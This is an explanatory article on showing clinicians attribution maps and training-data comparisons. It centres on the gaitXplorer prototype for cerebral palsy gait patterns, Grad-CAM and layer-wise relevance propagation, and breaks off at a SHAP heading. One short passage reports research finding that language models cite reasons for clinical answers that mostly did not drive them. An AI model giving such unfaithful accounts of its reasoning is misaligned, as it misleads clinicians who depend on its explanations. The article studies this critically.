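# Letting clinicians check a model's reasons: interactive visualisation of attributions and training data

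## What clinicians are asked to check, and why accuracy does not settle it

A medical classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to one of several classes. For example, it might name a child's walking pattern from recorded leg movements. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels in the training data, which in this example are recordings of several hundred legs that specialists have already sorted. The result is often a neural network with too many numerical weights for anyone to read as a list of reasons. Some classifiers therefore come with an interactive display that shows a clinician which parts of a patient's data drove the classification and what the patients in the training data looked like. The clinician then judges whether the classification rests on clinically important features or on incidental patterns in the data.

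One such display is gaitXplorer, a prototype for analysing how children with cerebral palsy walk. Cerebral palsy is a group of movement disorders that mostly stem from brain lesions around the time of birth. Rind, Unglaube and colleagues developed the prototype with gait specialists at an orthopaedic hospital in Vienna and describe it in *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis* (2022). They worried that, without some view into the model, nobody could tell whether its predictions came from clinically relevant features or from bias in the data, such as differences in walking speed or misplaced markers (the small reflective balls on the skin that the cameras track).

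### How a good score can hide a bad reason

Developers routinely test a classifier by holding back some patients' data, training on the rest, and counting the correct answers on the held-out patients. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical bearing on it. The held-out patients usually passed through the same hospitals and scanners as the training patients, so the shortcut works on them too and raises the score.

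Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained a network to detect fractures on 17,587 hip radiographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-out radiographs. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Networks of the same design could also identify the scanner model from the image, with an AUC of 1.00. The researchers then assembled new test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects. Matching for age and sex lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.76. Matching for pain, recent falls and body mass index as well lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the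 priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Not every classifier fails this way. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also cautions that a model's internal representation can contain information about the scanner or hospital without the predictions depending on it. The collapse in performance under matching is therefore much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the perfect score for scanner identification.

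The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2019. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain that is visible on the X-ray. They deliberately skewed a training set so that three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others had none. A standard network trained on it scored an AUC of 0.995 on test patients who had both a drain and pneumothorax, or neither. On patients who had only one of the two, it scored 0.23, which is far worse than guessing. In about three of every four pairs, the network gave a higher score to the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to the patient with pneumothorax and no drain, who may not have been treated yet. Two foundation models (large image models that other developers adapt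 to their own tasks) did better on these mismatched patients, with AUCs of 0.57 and 0.64, but still scored far below their 0.9 or so on the matched ones. The test set had only 100 images.

Both experiments required someone to have identified and recorded the suspect variable beforehand. Researchers cannot balance a test set for a variable they have not thought of. A clinician with a display might help find such variables by noticing that the classifier depends on something it should not.

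### What the software computes and what the clinician knows

The software provides an attribution, a set of relevance scores that measure how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. On a chest X-ray, the scores form a heat map, which may be brightest over the lung or over a chest drain. On a gait recording, they are shown along the curves, so a specialist can see, for example, high relevance at the knee in the middle of the step.

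An explanation can also show the training data, such as a summary of past patients, instead of how the model weights features. This is called a data-centric explanation. For example, the new patient's ankle curve can be drawn over the average curve of all the children whom specialists labelled with one gait pattern.

The software cannot compute whether the highlighted parts have anything to do with the disease, because the labels record only which class each leg belongs to, not why. The clinician has to supply that knowledge. A gait specialist knows that the ankle angle is the main characteristic of true equinus, one of the four patterns in gaitXplorer, and a radiologist knows that a chest drain is a treatment.

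Clinicians seem to want to check a model's reasons. All the intensive-care and emergency staff who took part in *What Clinicians Want* (2019) wanted to understand which clinically relevant features a model used and how these fitted current medical evidence. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers gave clinicians a model of cerebral palsy risk without explanations, to find out what they would ask for. The clinicians wanted to compare their own judgement with the model's, and one later said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees." The developers had expected them to ask for technical accounts of the model's inner workings.

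Designing displays for such comparisons is part of visual analytics. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), from a European research project, defines the field as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualisations for understanding, reasoning and decision making on large and complex datasets. With an interactive display, unlike a printed heat map, a specialist who is surprised by high relevance at the knee can call up the average knee curve of another class, then look at the individual steps behind the patient's own average. VisMaster also describes analysts who use what they see to steer model building, which means changing a model through expert feedback. For example, a clinician might spot recordings with a misplaced marker and have the developers remove them and retrain the model.

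The general argument for visual analytics is that things go wrong at many points before a final score exists. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 200 papers and sorted the problems into five levels: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the finished model, and the evaluation and user's expectations. Faults at an early level carry over into later ones. One respondent to its questionnaire had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors, and reported that the model had counted activities such as cutting the grass as tremor, which a performance figure would not have revealed. The 27 respondents liked nearly every proposed use of visualisation, and clearly rejected only the proposition that a single well-designed performance metric would suffice. Almost all of them had trained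 in computer science or a related field, so their answers reflect the views of people who build models and are weak evidence of what clinicians think.

The collection had grown to 542 papers, 90 of them on health, by the time of *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025). The overview lists 196 of the 542 as not evaluated, so a good part of the case for visual analytics still rests on argument rather than evaluation. Chatzimparmpas also warns that people may tune the parameters of an explanation until it fits their assumptions. Experts who do this see their beliefs confirmed and learn nothing about the model.

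Clinicians may also fail to recognise a shortcut that a heat map highlights. Anyone can recognise surgical skin markings, or the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, as shortcuts once they are highlighted. But *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks exploited cues that are not obvious to humans. If the heat map covers an ordinary-looking patch of lung, a radiologist cannot tell from it whether the network used the tissue or a faint trace of the machine that took the picture.

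### "Joint human-machine reasoning"

Rind and colleagues call this division of labour "joint human-machine reasoning". They claim that their approach lets clinical experts engage in it and compare the grounding of the automated classification, meaning the regions of the patient's data that were relevant to the prediction, with their own expert knowledge. Clinicians could not make this comparison with a bare label. Rind and colleagues do not claim that the approach improves diagnoses, and their case study with two clinicians did not test for this. The reasoning is also mostly one-way, because a clinician can override a label but the prototype has no mechanism for changing the classifier when a clinician objects to the relevance scores. They leave this gap to future work.

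Woods used a similar phrase, "joint human-machine cognitive systems", in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985, and set a more demanding standard. Designers should treat the person and the machine as one system, which should perform better than either could alone. Woods objected to designs in which the machine proposes solutions and the person filters out the bad ones, because very little was known about how well people can do that. Woods preferred to treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony for a person to weigh. Attributions suit this approach fairly well because they give the clinician something to question. Only an experiment on decisions can show whether the clinician and the model together outperform either alone.

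### Four questions about one prediction

It is easy to run together four questions about such a system:

- Is the prediction correct?
- Is the explanation faithful? Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model actually used.
- Is the explanation plausible? Plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert expects.
- Does the clinician trust the system, in the sense of stating a willingness to depend on it?

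The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg. In their view, as *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises it, only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. To test it, a developer can delete the part of the image with the highest relevance and see whether the prediction changes. Judging plausibility requires an expert, or at least an expert's annotations. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background is implausible, because no tumour is there, but it accurately describes how the flawed classifier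 works.

An invented example from gait analysis illustrates accuracy, faithfulness, plausibility and trust. Suppose that in one hospital's training data the children with true equinus walked more slowly than the rest, and the classifier learned to rely on traces of slow walking in the gait curves. A slow-walking child with true equinus arrives and gets the right label. The attribution marks the traces of slow walking, so it is faithful, but the specialist expected it to mark the ankle, finds the explanation implausible and trusts the system less. Suppose the hospital then switches to an attribution method that marks the ankle whenever the label is true equinus, regardless of what the classifier computed. The label is still right, the explanation is now plausible but no longer faithful, and the specialist's trust recovers. The classifier has not changed, however, and it may well mislabel the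 next slow-walking child who has a different gait pattern.

At least one kind of system often gives plausible reasons that did not affect its answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the explanations that language models wrote for their own answers to clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the symptoms that the models cited had driven the answer, and the figure for anatomical terms, the best category, was 31.8%. Relevance scores are produced quite differently from written explanations, but with either one, a reader cannot tell from the plausibility of a reason whether it affected the answer.

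An implausible explanation does not mean the classifier is wrong either. For true equinus, gaitXplorer's classifier gave correct labels, but relevance was high at the hip and knee, while the clinicians expected it at the ankle. Rind and colleagues suggest that the classifier needed only some of the differences between the classes to distinguish them.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Most work on automation uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which here means whether the clinician accepts the model's label. Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004), holds that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical, as it is for most clinicians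 using a neural network. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, or may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. A trust score cannot replace a measure of any of these. In a made-up example, a classifier labels 100 legs, 80 of them correctly. One specialist follows 70 of the correct labels and overrides 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so she relies on the classifier appropriately in 85 cases. Another accepts every label, so he relies on it appropriately in 80 cases and over-relies on it in 20. The second specialist would report more trust. A display that made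 the first specialist behave like the second would look successful on a trust questionnaire, even though the number of wrong labels accepted would rise from 5 to 20.

When a classifier is very accurate, overall performance scores barely distinguish people who evaluate its suggestions from people who accept them all. Raees and Papangelis point out that the second group performs well but is merely complying, and nobody learns whether they could have caught an error. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) therefore want explanations to help users understand when and why to question an output, rather than simply raise their confidence. Their visual analytics tool, *XALIGN*, shows several explanations of one model side by side.

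Explanations do not by themselves ensure appropriate reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people somewhat more inclined to follow the advice, with no measurable difference between good advice and bad.

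*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI system's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. This may make it harder for clinicians to find shortcuts by looking at attributions, because a shortcut that survives testing mostly produces correct labels, and clinicians have the least reason to check the attributions when the label is correct.

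## A worked case: gait patterns in children with cerebral palsy

In the gaitXplorer case study, two clinicians examined the reasons behind correct labels because Rind and colleagues asked them to. Eight of the labels they saw were certainly correct, and they found the explanations for four of these suspicious. Their objections are easier to follow with some knowledge of what a gait laboratory measures and how the four gait patterns differ.

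### What a gait laboratory records

Cerebral palsy affects 1.5 to 3 of every 1,000 live births in Europe, according to *Gait analysis in children with cerebral palsy* (Armand, Decoulon and Bonnefoy-Mazure, 2016). About three quarters of these children can walk, and much of their treatment aims to preserve that ability. *Quantifying Rodda and Graham Gait Classification from 3D Makerless Kinematics* (Reddy, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a half of adults with cerebral palsy walk measurably worse by middle age. Doctors may treat stiff muscles, lengthen short ones surgically or fit braces. To choose between these treatments, they need to know which joints move abnormally and at what point in the step.

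In the laboratory, a child walks up and down a walkway about ten metres long, with reflective markers over particular points of the skeleton. Software combines the views of several infrared cameras to locate the markers in three dimensions, fits a model of the body to them and calculates the angle of each joint. Force plates in the floor measure the force of the floor pushing back on the foot, called the ground reaction force. According to Slijepčević (2024), in *Human Gait Analysis*, the Vienna hospital has each child walk until it has at least five recordings in which the child moved naturally and landed cleanly on a plate. (Slijepčević is one of the two first authors of the gaitXplorer study, and this doctoral thesis reprints a follow-up by the same team.) The joint angles are estimates because, as Armand and colleagues point out, misplaced markers and skin sliding over the bone cause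 errors.

Clinicians look at each joint in three planes. The sagittal plane is the view from the side and shows the joint bending and straightening. The frontal plane is the view from the front and shows movement towards or away from the body's midline. The transverse plane is the view from above and shows rotation.

A gait cycle runs from the moment one foot touches the floor until the same foot touches it again. The foot is on the ground for roughly the first 60% of the cycle (the stance phase) and swings forward for the rest (the swing phase). Software rescales every cycle to run from 0% to 100% so that clinicians can compare the knee angle at the same stage of a slow step and a quick one. A curve with one value at each percentage point, including 0 and 100, has 101 points.

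### Four patterns and the rule behind the labels

The four classes in gaitXplorer come from Rodda, Graham and colleagues (2004), in *Sagittal gait patterns in spastic diplegia*, who studied 187 children with a form of cerebral palsy that mainly affects both legs. They defined the patterns by the position of the ankle, knee, hip and pelvis during stance:

- **True equinus:** the ankle points the foot downwards, so the child walks on the toes. The knee and hip straighten fully, and the knee may even bend slightly backwards.
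- **Jump gait:** the ankle also points the foot downwards, but the knee and hip are too bent at the start of stance. They then straighten part of the way, which makes the child seem to jump up and down.
- **Apparent equinus:** the child walks on the toes, but the ankle is in its normal range. The heel is off the ground because the knee and hip stay bent.
- **Crouch gait:** the ankle bends too far upwards, with the shin tilting forward over the foot, and the knee and hip are too bent throughout stance.

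The distinction between true and apparent equinus matters for surgery. In both, an observer sees the child on tiptoe. In true equinus, tight calf muscles dominate the pattern, and treatment focuses on them. In apparent equinus, the ankle already moves normally, so Rodda and colleagues usually advise against surgery to lengthen the calf. They present their treatment advice as broad guidelines and warn against using it as a recipe.

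Armand and colleagues describe the gait patterns as a continuum of deviations rather than well-separated groups, and a child can move along it. Rodda and colleagues followed 34 children for at least a year without surgery or treatment for spasticity, and half of the 68 legs had changed pattern by the second analysis. Specialists also disagree about how to classify a child. Six experienced surgeons and physiotherapists classified ten children from curves and videos, twice, two weeks apart. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.74 the first time and 0.60 the second. For jump gait alone, it fell from 0.76 to 0.31. For clinicians judging by observation, without the curves, Reddy and colleagues cite kappas of 0.67 for experienced raters and 0.37 for less experienced ones.

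The gaitXplorer team avoided some of this disagreement by labelling the training data with a fixed rule, which Sangeux, Rodda and Graham (2015), in *Sagittal gait patterns in cerebral palsy*, had developed to replace judgement by eye. The rule uses only the sagittal angles of the ankle and the knee, and only the part of the cycle between 20% and 45%, when the leg is bearing weight. For each of the two joints, a computer calculates a score:

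score = (child's average angle − average angle in unimpaired children) ÷ standard deviation in unimpaired children

A negative ankle score means the foot points too far down, and a positive knee score means the knee is too bent. Reddy and colleagues give the thresholds for the four patterns as follows.

| Pattern | Ankle score | Knee score |
|---|---|---|
| True equinus | below −1 | below 1 |
| Jump gait | below −1 | above 1 |
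| Apparent equinus | between −1 and 1 | above 1 |
| Crouch gait | above 1 | above 1 |

When Sangeux and colleagues compared their rule with the judgement of an expert clinician on 200 legs, the two agreed on 196.

This makes gait analysis an unusually good place to try out explanations. The label follows from two curves over a quarter of the gait cycle, so the team knew in advance which parts of the data a clinically sensible classifier might use. There is no such formula for pneumonia on an X-ray. Slijepčević expects a trustworthy model to base its decisions on the same regions as the rule. The rule also limits the classifier's practical value, because a hospital that has recorded the joint angles can work out the class with two subtractions and two divisions, without a neural network. gaitXplorer is therefore more interesting as a trial of the display than as a new diagnostic tool.

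### From 355 legs to one prediction

The data came from the hospital's existing records of 257 children with cerebral palsy who could walk independently and had clear gait abnormalities. They had 355 affected legs in total. The classifier handles each leg separately, which suits the condition because 30 of the 174 children with an abnormal pattern in the study by Rodda and colleagues had a different pattern in each leg.

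The hospital's standard report contains 29 curves for each leg. Rind and colleagues gave the classifier the 14 that the clinicians mainly rely on:

- the angles of the pelvis, hip and knee in all three planes (nine curves);
- the angle of the ankle in the sagittal and transverse planes (two curves);
- the ground reaction force in three directions (three curves).

They averaged all the steps from a session into one curve per signal, rescaled the signals to a common range and joined them end to end. This gave a row of 1,414 numbers for each leg, with 101 points for each of the 14 signals.

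The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along this row and learns which local shapes help to tell the classes apart. It has four layers of filters, then a layer of 512 units and four outputs, one for each gait pattern. The pattern with the highest output becomes the label. A leg that fits none of the four patterns still gets one of these labels, because the network has no output for "something else". Rind and colleagues note that most patients have two or more gait abnormalities, some in the frontal or transverse plane, and that the classifier cannot output such combinations.

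The attributions come from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of the last layer of filters to calculate a relevance score for each point of the 14 curves. The other 15 curves in the report, which include the turning forces and the power at each joint, have no relevance scores because the classifier never received them.

Rind and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy. Slijepčević's follow-up, on a somewhat larger set of 375 legs from the same hospital, gives some idea of what is achievable. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, labelled 93.4% of legs correctly, compared with 34.4% for always choosing the most common class. Convolutional networks did worse than the random forest whenever joint angles were available, and all the models did clearly better on the legs they had trained on than on new ones. The follow-up networks differ in some details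 from the one in gaitXplorer, so their scores do not establish its accuracy.

### What the clinician sees

Rind and colleagues based the display on the report the hospital's clinicians already used. A list on the left of the screen shows the new patients with their automatic labels, and the selected patient's data take up about three quarters of the screen. Each plot shows one measurement over the gait cycle, with the left leg in blue and the right leg in red. The plots form a grid with a column for each plane and a row for each type of measurement at each joint. Thin vertical lines mark when each foot touches and leaves the ground. The clinician can zoom in on a plot or bring up the individual steps that make up the average.

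This familiar view is the standard mode, and the prototype adds two others. In the explainability mode, colour intensity shows relevance, so a highly relevant stretch of the knee curve appears in strong blue or red and a less relevant one appears pale. The display uses only three levels: low for scores under one third, middle for scores from one third up to two thirds, and high for the rest. Rind and colleagues assumed that clinicians would find continuous shading hard to read and compare, and they cite social science research in favour of simple explanations. With three levels, scores of 0.35 and 0.65 look the same, while 0.65 and 0.68 look different. Clinicians can see the exact score by pointing at the curve.

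The group comparison mode is a data-centric explanation. The clinician picks a gait pattern, and the display draws the average curve of the patients with that label in purple, with a band of one standard deviation on either side. If the classifier has labelled a leg as crouch gait, the clinician can see whether its ankle curve lies inside the crouch band.

The full grid does not fit on the screen, so a small heatmap in the top right corner summarises it. Each stripe stands for one plot, and clicking on a stripe scrolls to that plot. In the standard mode, a bright patch marks a moment when the left and right legs differ. In the group comparison mode, it marks a moment when at least one leg is far from the group average. In the explainability mode, the heatmap shows the higher of the two legs' relevance values at each moment, so a clinician has to go to the plot to find out which leg it belongs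 to.

Above the plots, the clinician can confirm the automatic label or replace it with another class, which leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

### What the clinicians liked, rejected and ignored

Both clinicians worked in gait analysis at the hospital, one for more than 29 years and the other for seven. They took part in three group interviews by video call, each about an hour long. A researcher shared a screen and operated the prototype while the clinicians said what they wanted to see. They also received screenshots of eight patients, which they inspected independently.

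They found the display clear, liked its familiar layout, and thought three levels of relevance were enough. They asked for a legend, mainly to explain how the display treats stretches with no relevance, and noted that the shading becomes unreadable where the blue and red curves overlap. They could still read the score there by pointing at the curve.

Rind and colleagues had prepared an alternative that drew the exact relevance as a filled area along the bottom of each plot. The clinicians liked it at first, but on closer inspection found the overlapping areas and mixed colours hard to interpret. They preferred the shaded curves to anything that put more on the screen. They also rejected a heatmap with different colours for each mode, because learning three colour schemes seemed a greater burden than occasionally forgetting which mode was on. After the first interview, the team doubled the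 height of the heatmap's stripes from 5 to 10 pixels, added small labels and removed six rows that clinicians do not need for cerebral palsy.

The senior clinician then said he had used rather little of this when reading the cases. He went through the plots from top to bottom, as he always does with a report, and so skipped the heatmap. He had the explainability mode on but ignored the shading and decided from the curves alone which gait pattern the child had. He looked at the relevance scores only afterwards, to compare them with his decision and expectations. The clinicians had called the group comparison a good and interesting addition, but he skipped it too because he already knew what each group's curves look like.

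The heatmap and the group comparison might still help a less experienced clinician who has not memorised the typical curves, but the case study did not include one. The study does show that asking experts whether they like a feature is a poor way to find out whether they will use it.

The clinician settled on a gait pattern before he looked at the relevance scores, so the shading could not draw his attention to the parts of the curves that supported the classifier's label. This made his judgement a fairly independent check, although the label was on the screen all along and the design does not guarantee that clinicians will work in this order. Slijepčević hopes that automatic classification will speed up diagnosis, but a clinician who makes the whole diagnosis before auditing the classifier needs longer than one who has no classifier.

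### Sixteen legs

To simulate the arrival of new patients, Rind and colleagues drew eight children at random, requiring that the left legs include two examples of each gait pattern and that the classifier had labelled all eight left legs correctly. They did not tell the clinicians this in advance. The sample also included the children's right legs, but they do not report whether the classifier labelled those correctly. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the explanations looked plausible or suspicious.

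The clinicians found 6 of the 16 explanations plausible and 8 suspicious, and disagreed on the other 2. The study lists the verdicts by patient, and the screenshots in *Supplemental Material for Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Rind, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2022) show the gait pattern of each leg.

| Gait pattern | Legs | Plausible | Suspicious | Diverging answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
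| True equinus | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Jump gait | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent equinus | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Crouch gait | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **All legs** | **16** | **6** | **8** | **2** |
| Left legs only (all labelled correctly) | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The explanations for true equinus failed every time. In one child with true equinus in both legs, the knee angle in the frontal plane had high relevance, as the clinicians expected, but the ankle angle in the sagittal plane, the pattern's main characteristic, had low relevance. The ankle angle may not have been necessary for the classification, since jump gait has a similar ankle position.

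The clinicians raised a similar objection about a child with crouch gait in both legs. Crouch gait has a characteristic knee curve in the sagittal plane, but the relevance there was moderate at most. They judged the explanations for both legs of the second child with crouch gait plausible, so the gait pattern alone does not explain which explanations they accepted. In the case where the two clinicians disagreed, both found the highlighted regions plausible, but one had expected higher relevance at the knee.

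The clinicians complained that relevance was missing where they expected it, or high where they saw nothing characteristic of the pattern. Both problems often occurred in the same leg. Missing relevance was the more common complaint and reduced their confidence in the classifier more.

The verdicts on jump gait fit this well. The clinicians accepted all three of its explanations, even though these had much larger regions of high relevance than those of the other patterns. If experts object more to missing highlights than to extra ones, choosing an attribution method by their approval could favour one that highlights nearly everything but reveals less about what the classifier used. Three legs from two children are far too few to establish this, but a larger study could easily test it.

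The other numbers are small too. Even if the eight left legs are a fair sample, finding four suspicious explanations among them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. The 16 legs are also not independent observations. Five children had the same gait pattern in both legs, and in each of them both legs got the same verdict.

### How far the findings reach

The four suspicious explanations of correct labels show that a classifier can be right for reasons that experienced clinicians distrust. The clinicians could also name the joint and the plane that bothered them. A developer can investigate a specific complaint like "the ankle should matter here" more easily than a general feeling of unease.

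The study provides no evidence on whether the display helps anyone catch a mistake, because the clinicians saw no left leg with a wrong label. A clinician could use suspicion as a warning only if explanations of wrong labels looked more suspicious than explanations of correct ones, and this remains unknown. If the two clinicians had replaced every label whose explanation looked suspicious, they would have discarded four of the eight correct labels on the left legs and corrected no errors.

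The evidence on trust is also thin, despite the word "trustworthy" in the paper's title. Rind and colleagues, who presented the work at a workshop on trust and expertise in visual analytics in October 2022, set out to study how gait analysts trust the classifications and explanations. They asked the clinicians about trust in interviews, but they did not measure it before and after the clinicians saw the explanations, or show the same labels without explanations for comparison. The clinicians said that a transparent display is essential for gaining trust in automatic classification, but they also voiced concerns about this classifier. Seeing the explanations may have raised their opinion of the display while lowering their trust in the classifier, which would be the right result if the classifier is flawed.

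Both clinicians co-authored the study and helped conceive the approach, which Rind and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The clinicians' praise for the layout deserves little weight, because the layout copies their own hospital's report. Their criticism of the explanations is more informative, since they had no obvious motive to find fault with a system they had helped design. Other clinicians might still judge the same explanations differently, because these two knew the project and the patient groups well and neither had to operate the prototype without help.

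The eight "new" patients may also not have been new to the classifier. Rind and colleagues write that they trained it on data from the 257 children and drew the eight as a subsample, but they do not say whether they excluded those eight from training. If they did not, the clinicians saw explanations for cases the classifier had already learned from, and explanations for unfamiliar patients might look different.

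The study did not test whether the relevance scores were faithful. Low relevance at the ankle could mean that the classifier did not use the ankle, or that it did and Grad-CAM failed to show this.

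## Computing attributions and testing that they are faithful

Grad-CAM's formula can cause it to miss evidence that a classifier used. Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, two other common attribution methods, can miss different kinds of evidence. Developers need to test the attributions from any of these methods before clinicians rely on them.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network has a number of filters (64 in gaitXplorer). Let Aₖ(i) be the activity of filter k at position i, and let y be the network's score for the class in question. Grad-CAM first calculates a weight for each filter:

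αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

The derivative ∂y/∂Aₖ(i) is the rate at which y would rise if the filter became slightly more active at position i. Z is the number of positions, so αₖ is an average over the whole input. The relevance of a position is the weighted sum of the filters' activity there, with negative totals set to zero:

relevance(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

Software then stretches this short row of scores to the length of the input. The method needs access to the internals of a convolutional network, but it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is fast, which probably helps explain its popularity. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 of the 47 studies that explained their models used Grad-CAM, and three used SHAP.

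Setting negative totals to zero discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because regions with negative influence probably belong to other objects in the image, and their maps located objects less well without this step. In gait analysis, evidence against a class matters. A knee that is slightly too bent counts against true equinus, but Grad-CAM gives it a relevance of zero, the same as a part of the curve that the network ignored. The legend that the gaitXplorer clinicians asked for would have to list both meanings of zero.

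The averaging in the first formula can also mislead. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that this averaging does no harm in networks that average each filter's activity over the whole image before scoring the classes. In those networks, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map adds up to the class score, apart from a constant. The gaitXplorer network instead passes every position separately to its layer of 512 units, so the same filter can count for true equinus at the ankle and against it at the hip, but Grad-CAM gives the filter a single weight.

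In an invented case with four positions, the derivative is +4 at the ankle and −2 at each of the other three, so the average is −0.5. If the filter is active only at the ankle, its activity raises the score for true equinus, but Grad-CAM multiplies that activity by −0.5 and the ankle gets no relevance. A classifier that relied on the ankle could therefore produce the maps that the clinicians found suspicious. It is unknown whether this happened in gaitXplorer.

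### How finely Grad-CAM can divide a gait cycle

The resolution of gaitXplorer's maps follows from its architecture. Rind and colleagues published the architecture but did not report the figures below, which are calculated from it. Each of the four convolutional layers roughly halves the number of positions, because its filters, which span three neighbouring values, move two values at a time.

| Layer | Positions | Spacing in input points | Input points behind each position |
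|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,414 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 706 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 352 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 175 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 87 | 16 | 31 |

This assumes the filters stop at the ends of the row. If the software pads the ends with zeros instead, the last layer has 89 positions and the spacing stays the same.

Grad-CAM produces about six scores for a curve of 101 points, one for every 16% of the gait cycle. Each score depends on about 30% of the cycle. The rule behind the labels uses the part of the cycle between 20% and 45%, which is shorter than the stretch behind a single score. A map at this resolution can show that the middle of stance was relevant, but not which moment within it. The display gives a relevance score for every point under the cursor, but most of these scores are interpolated between the 87 that Grad-CAM computed.

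The filters also run across the joins between the 14 signals. Without padding, 25 of the 87 positions cover a join. One, for example, covers the last 21 points of the first signal and the first 10 points of the second. If something at the end of the first signal affects the prediction, part of the relevance can appear at the start of the second, which may belong to a different joint or plane. Relevance within about 15 points of a join is therefore ambiguous. This range includes the start of stance, where excessive bending of the knee and hip is most indicative of jump gait.

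Developers could avoid the joins by feeding the signals in as parallel channels. They could also take the map from the third layer, where the scores are only eight points apart. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM is much worse at distinguishing classes in earlier layers. The remaining option is to use a method that scores every input point directly.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

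Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed such a method. It starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every input has a share. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, set out the steps for gait data. Suppose unit j holds an amount of relevance Rⱼ. Each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ, which is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection:

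Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to unit j. A unit usually feeds into several others, so its own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 3 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 3. Because this holds at every layer, the final scores add up to the class score, apart from any relevance assigned to the network's constant terms. Scores can be negative, so a display can use one colour for evidence for a class and another for evidence against it.

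The basic rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9.9 sum to only 0.1, so their shares are 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Developers can prevent this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 9.1 and −9 times the unit's relevance, but they now add up to only about 0.09 times that relevance, and the rest is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this rule with ε = 1 for the final classification layer and a different rule for the convolutional layers. A clinician looking at a finished map cannot tell which rules the developers chose, although other rules would have produced a different map.

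The definition of zᵢⱼ also means that an input of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance under these rules, even when its low value is important. The gaitXplorer team rescaled each signal by its minimum and maximum. If the lowest ankle angle became 0, the foot's most downward-pointing position, which is the clearest sign of true equinus, would get no relevance. Replacing Grad-CAM with layer-wise relevance propagation would give finer maps, but it could leave the ankle just as pale unless the developers also changed the scaling or the rule for the first layer.

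The method suits neural networks when each input, such as a point on a gait curve, should get a signed score. It requires access to all the weights and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

### Shapley values and SHAP

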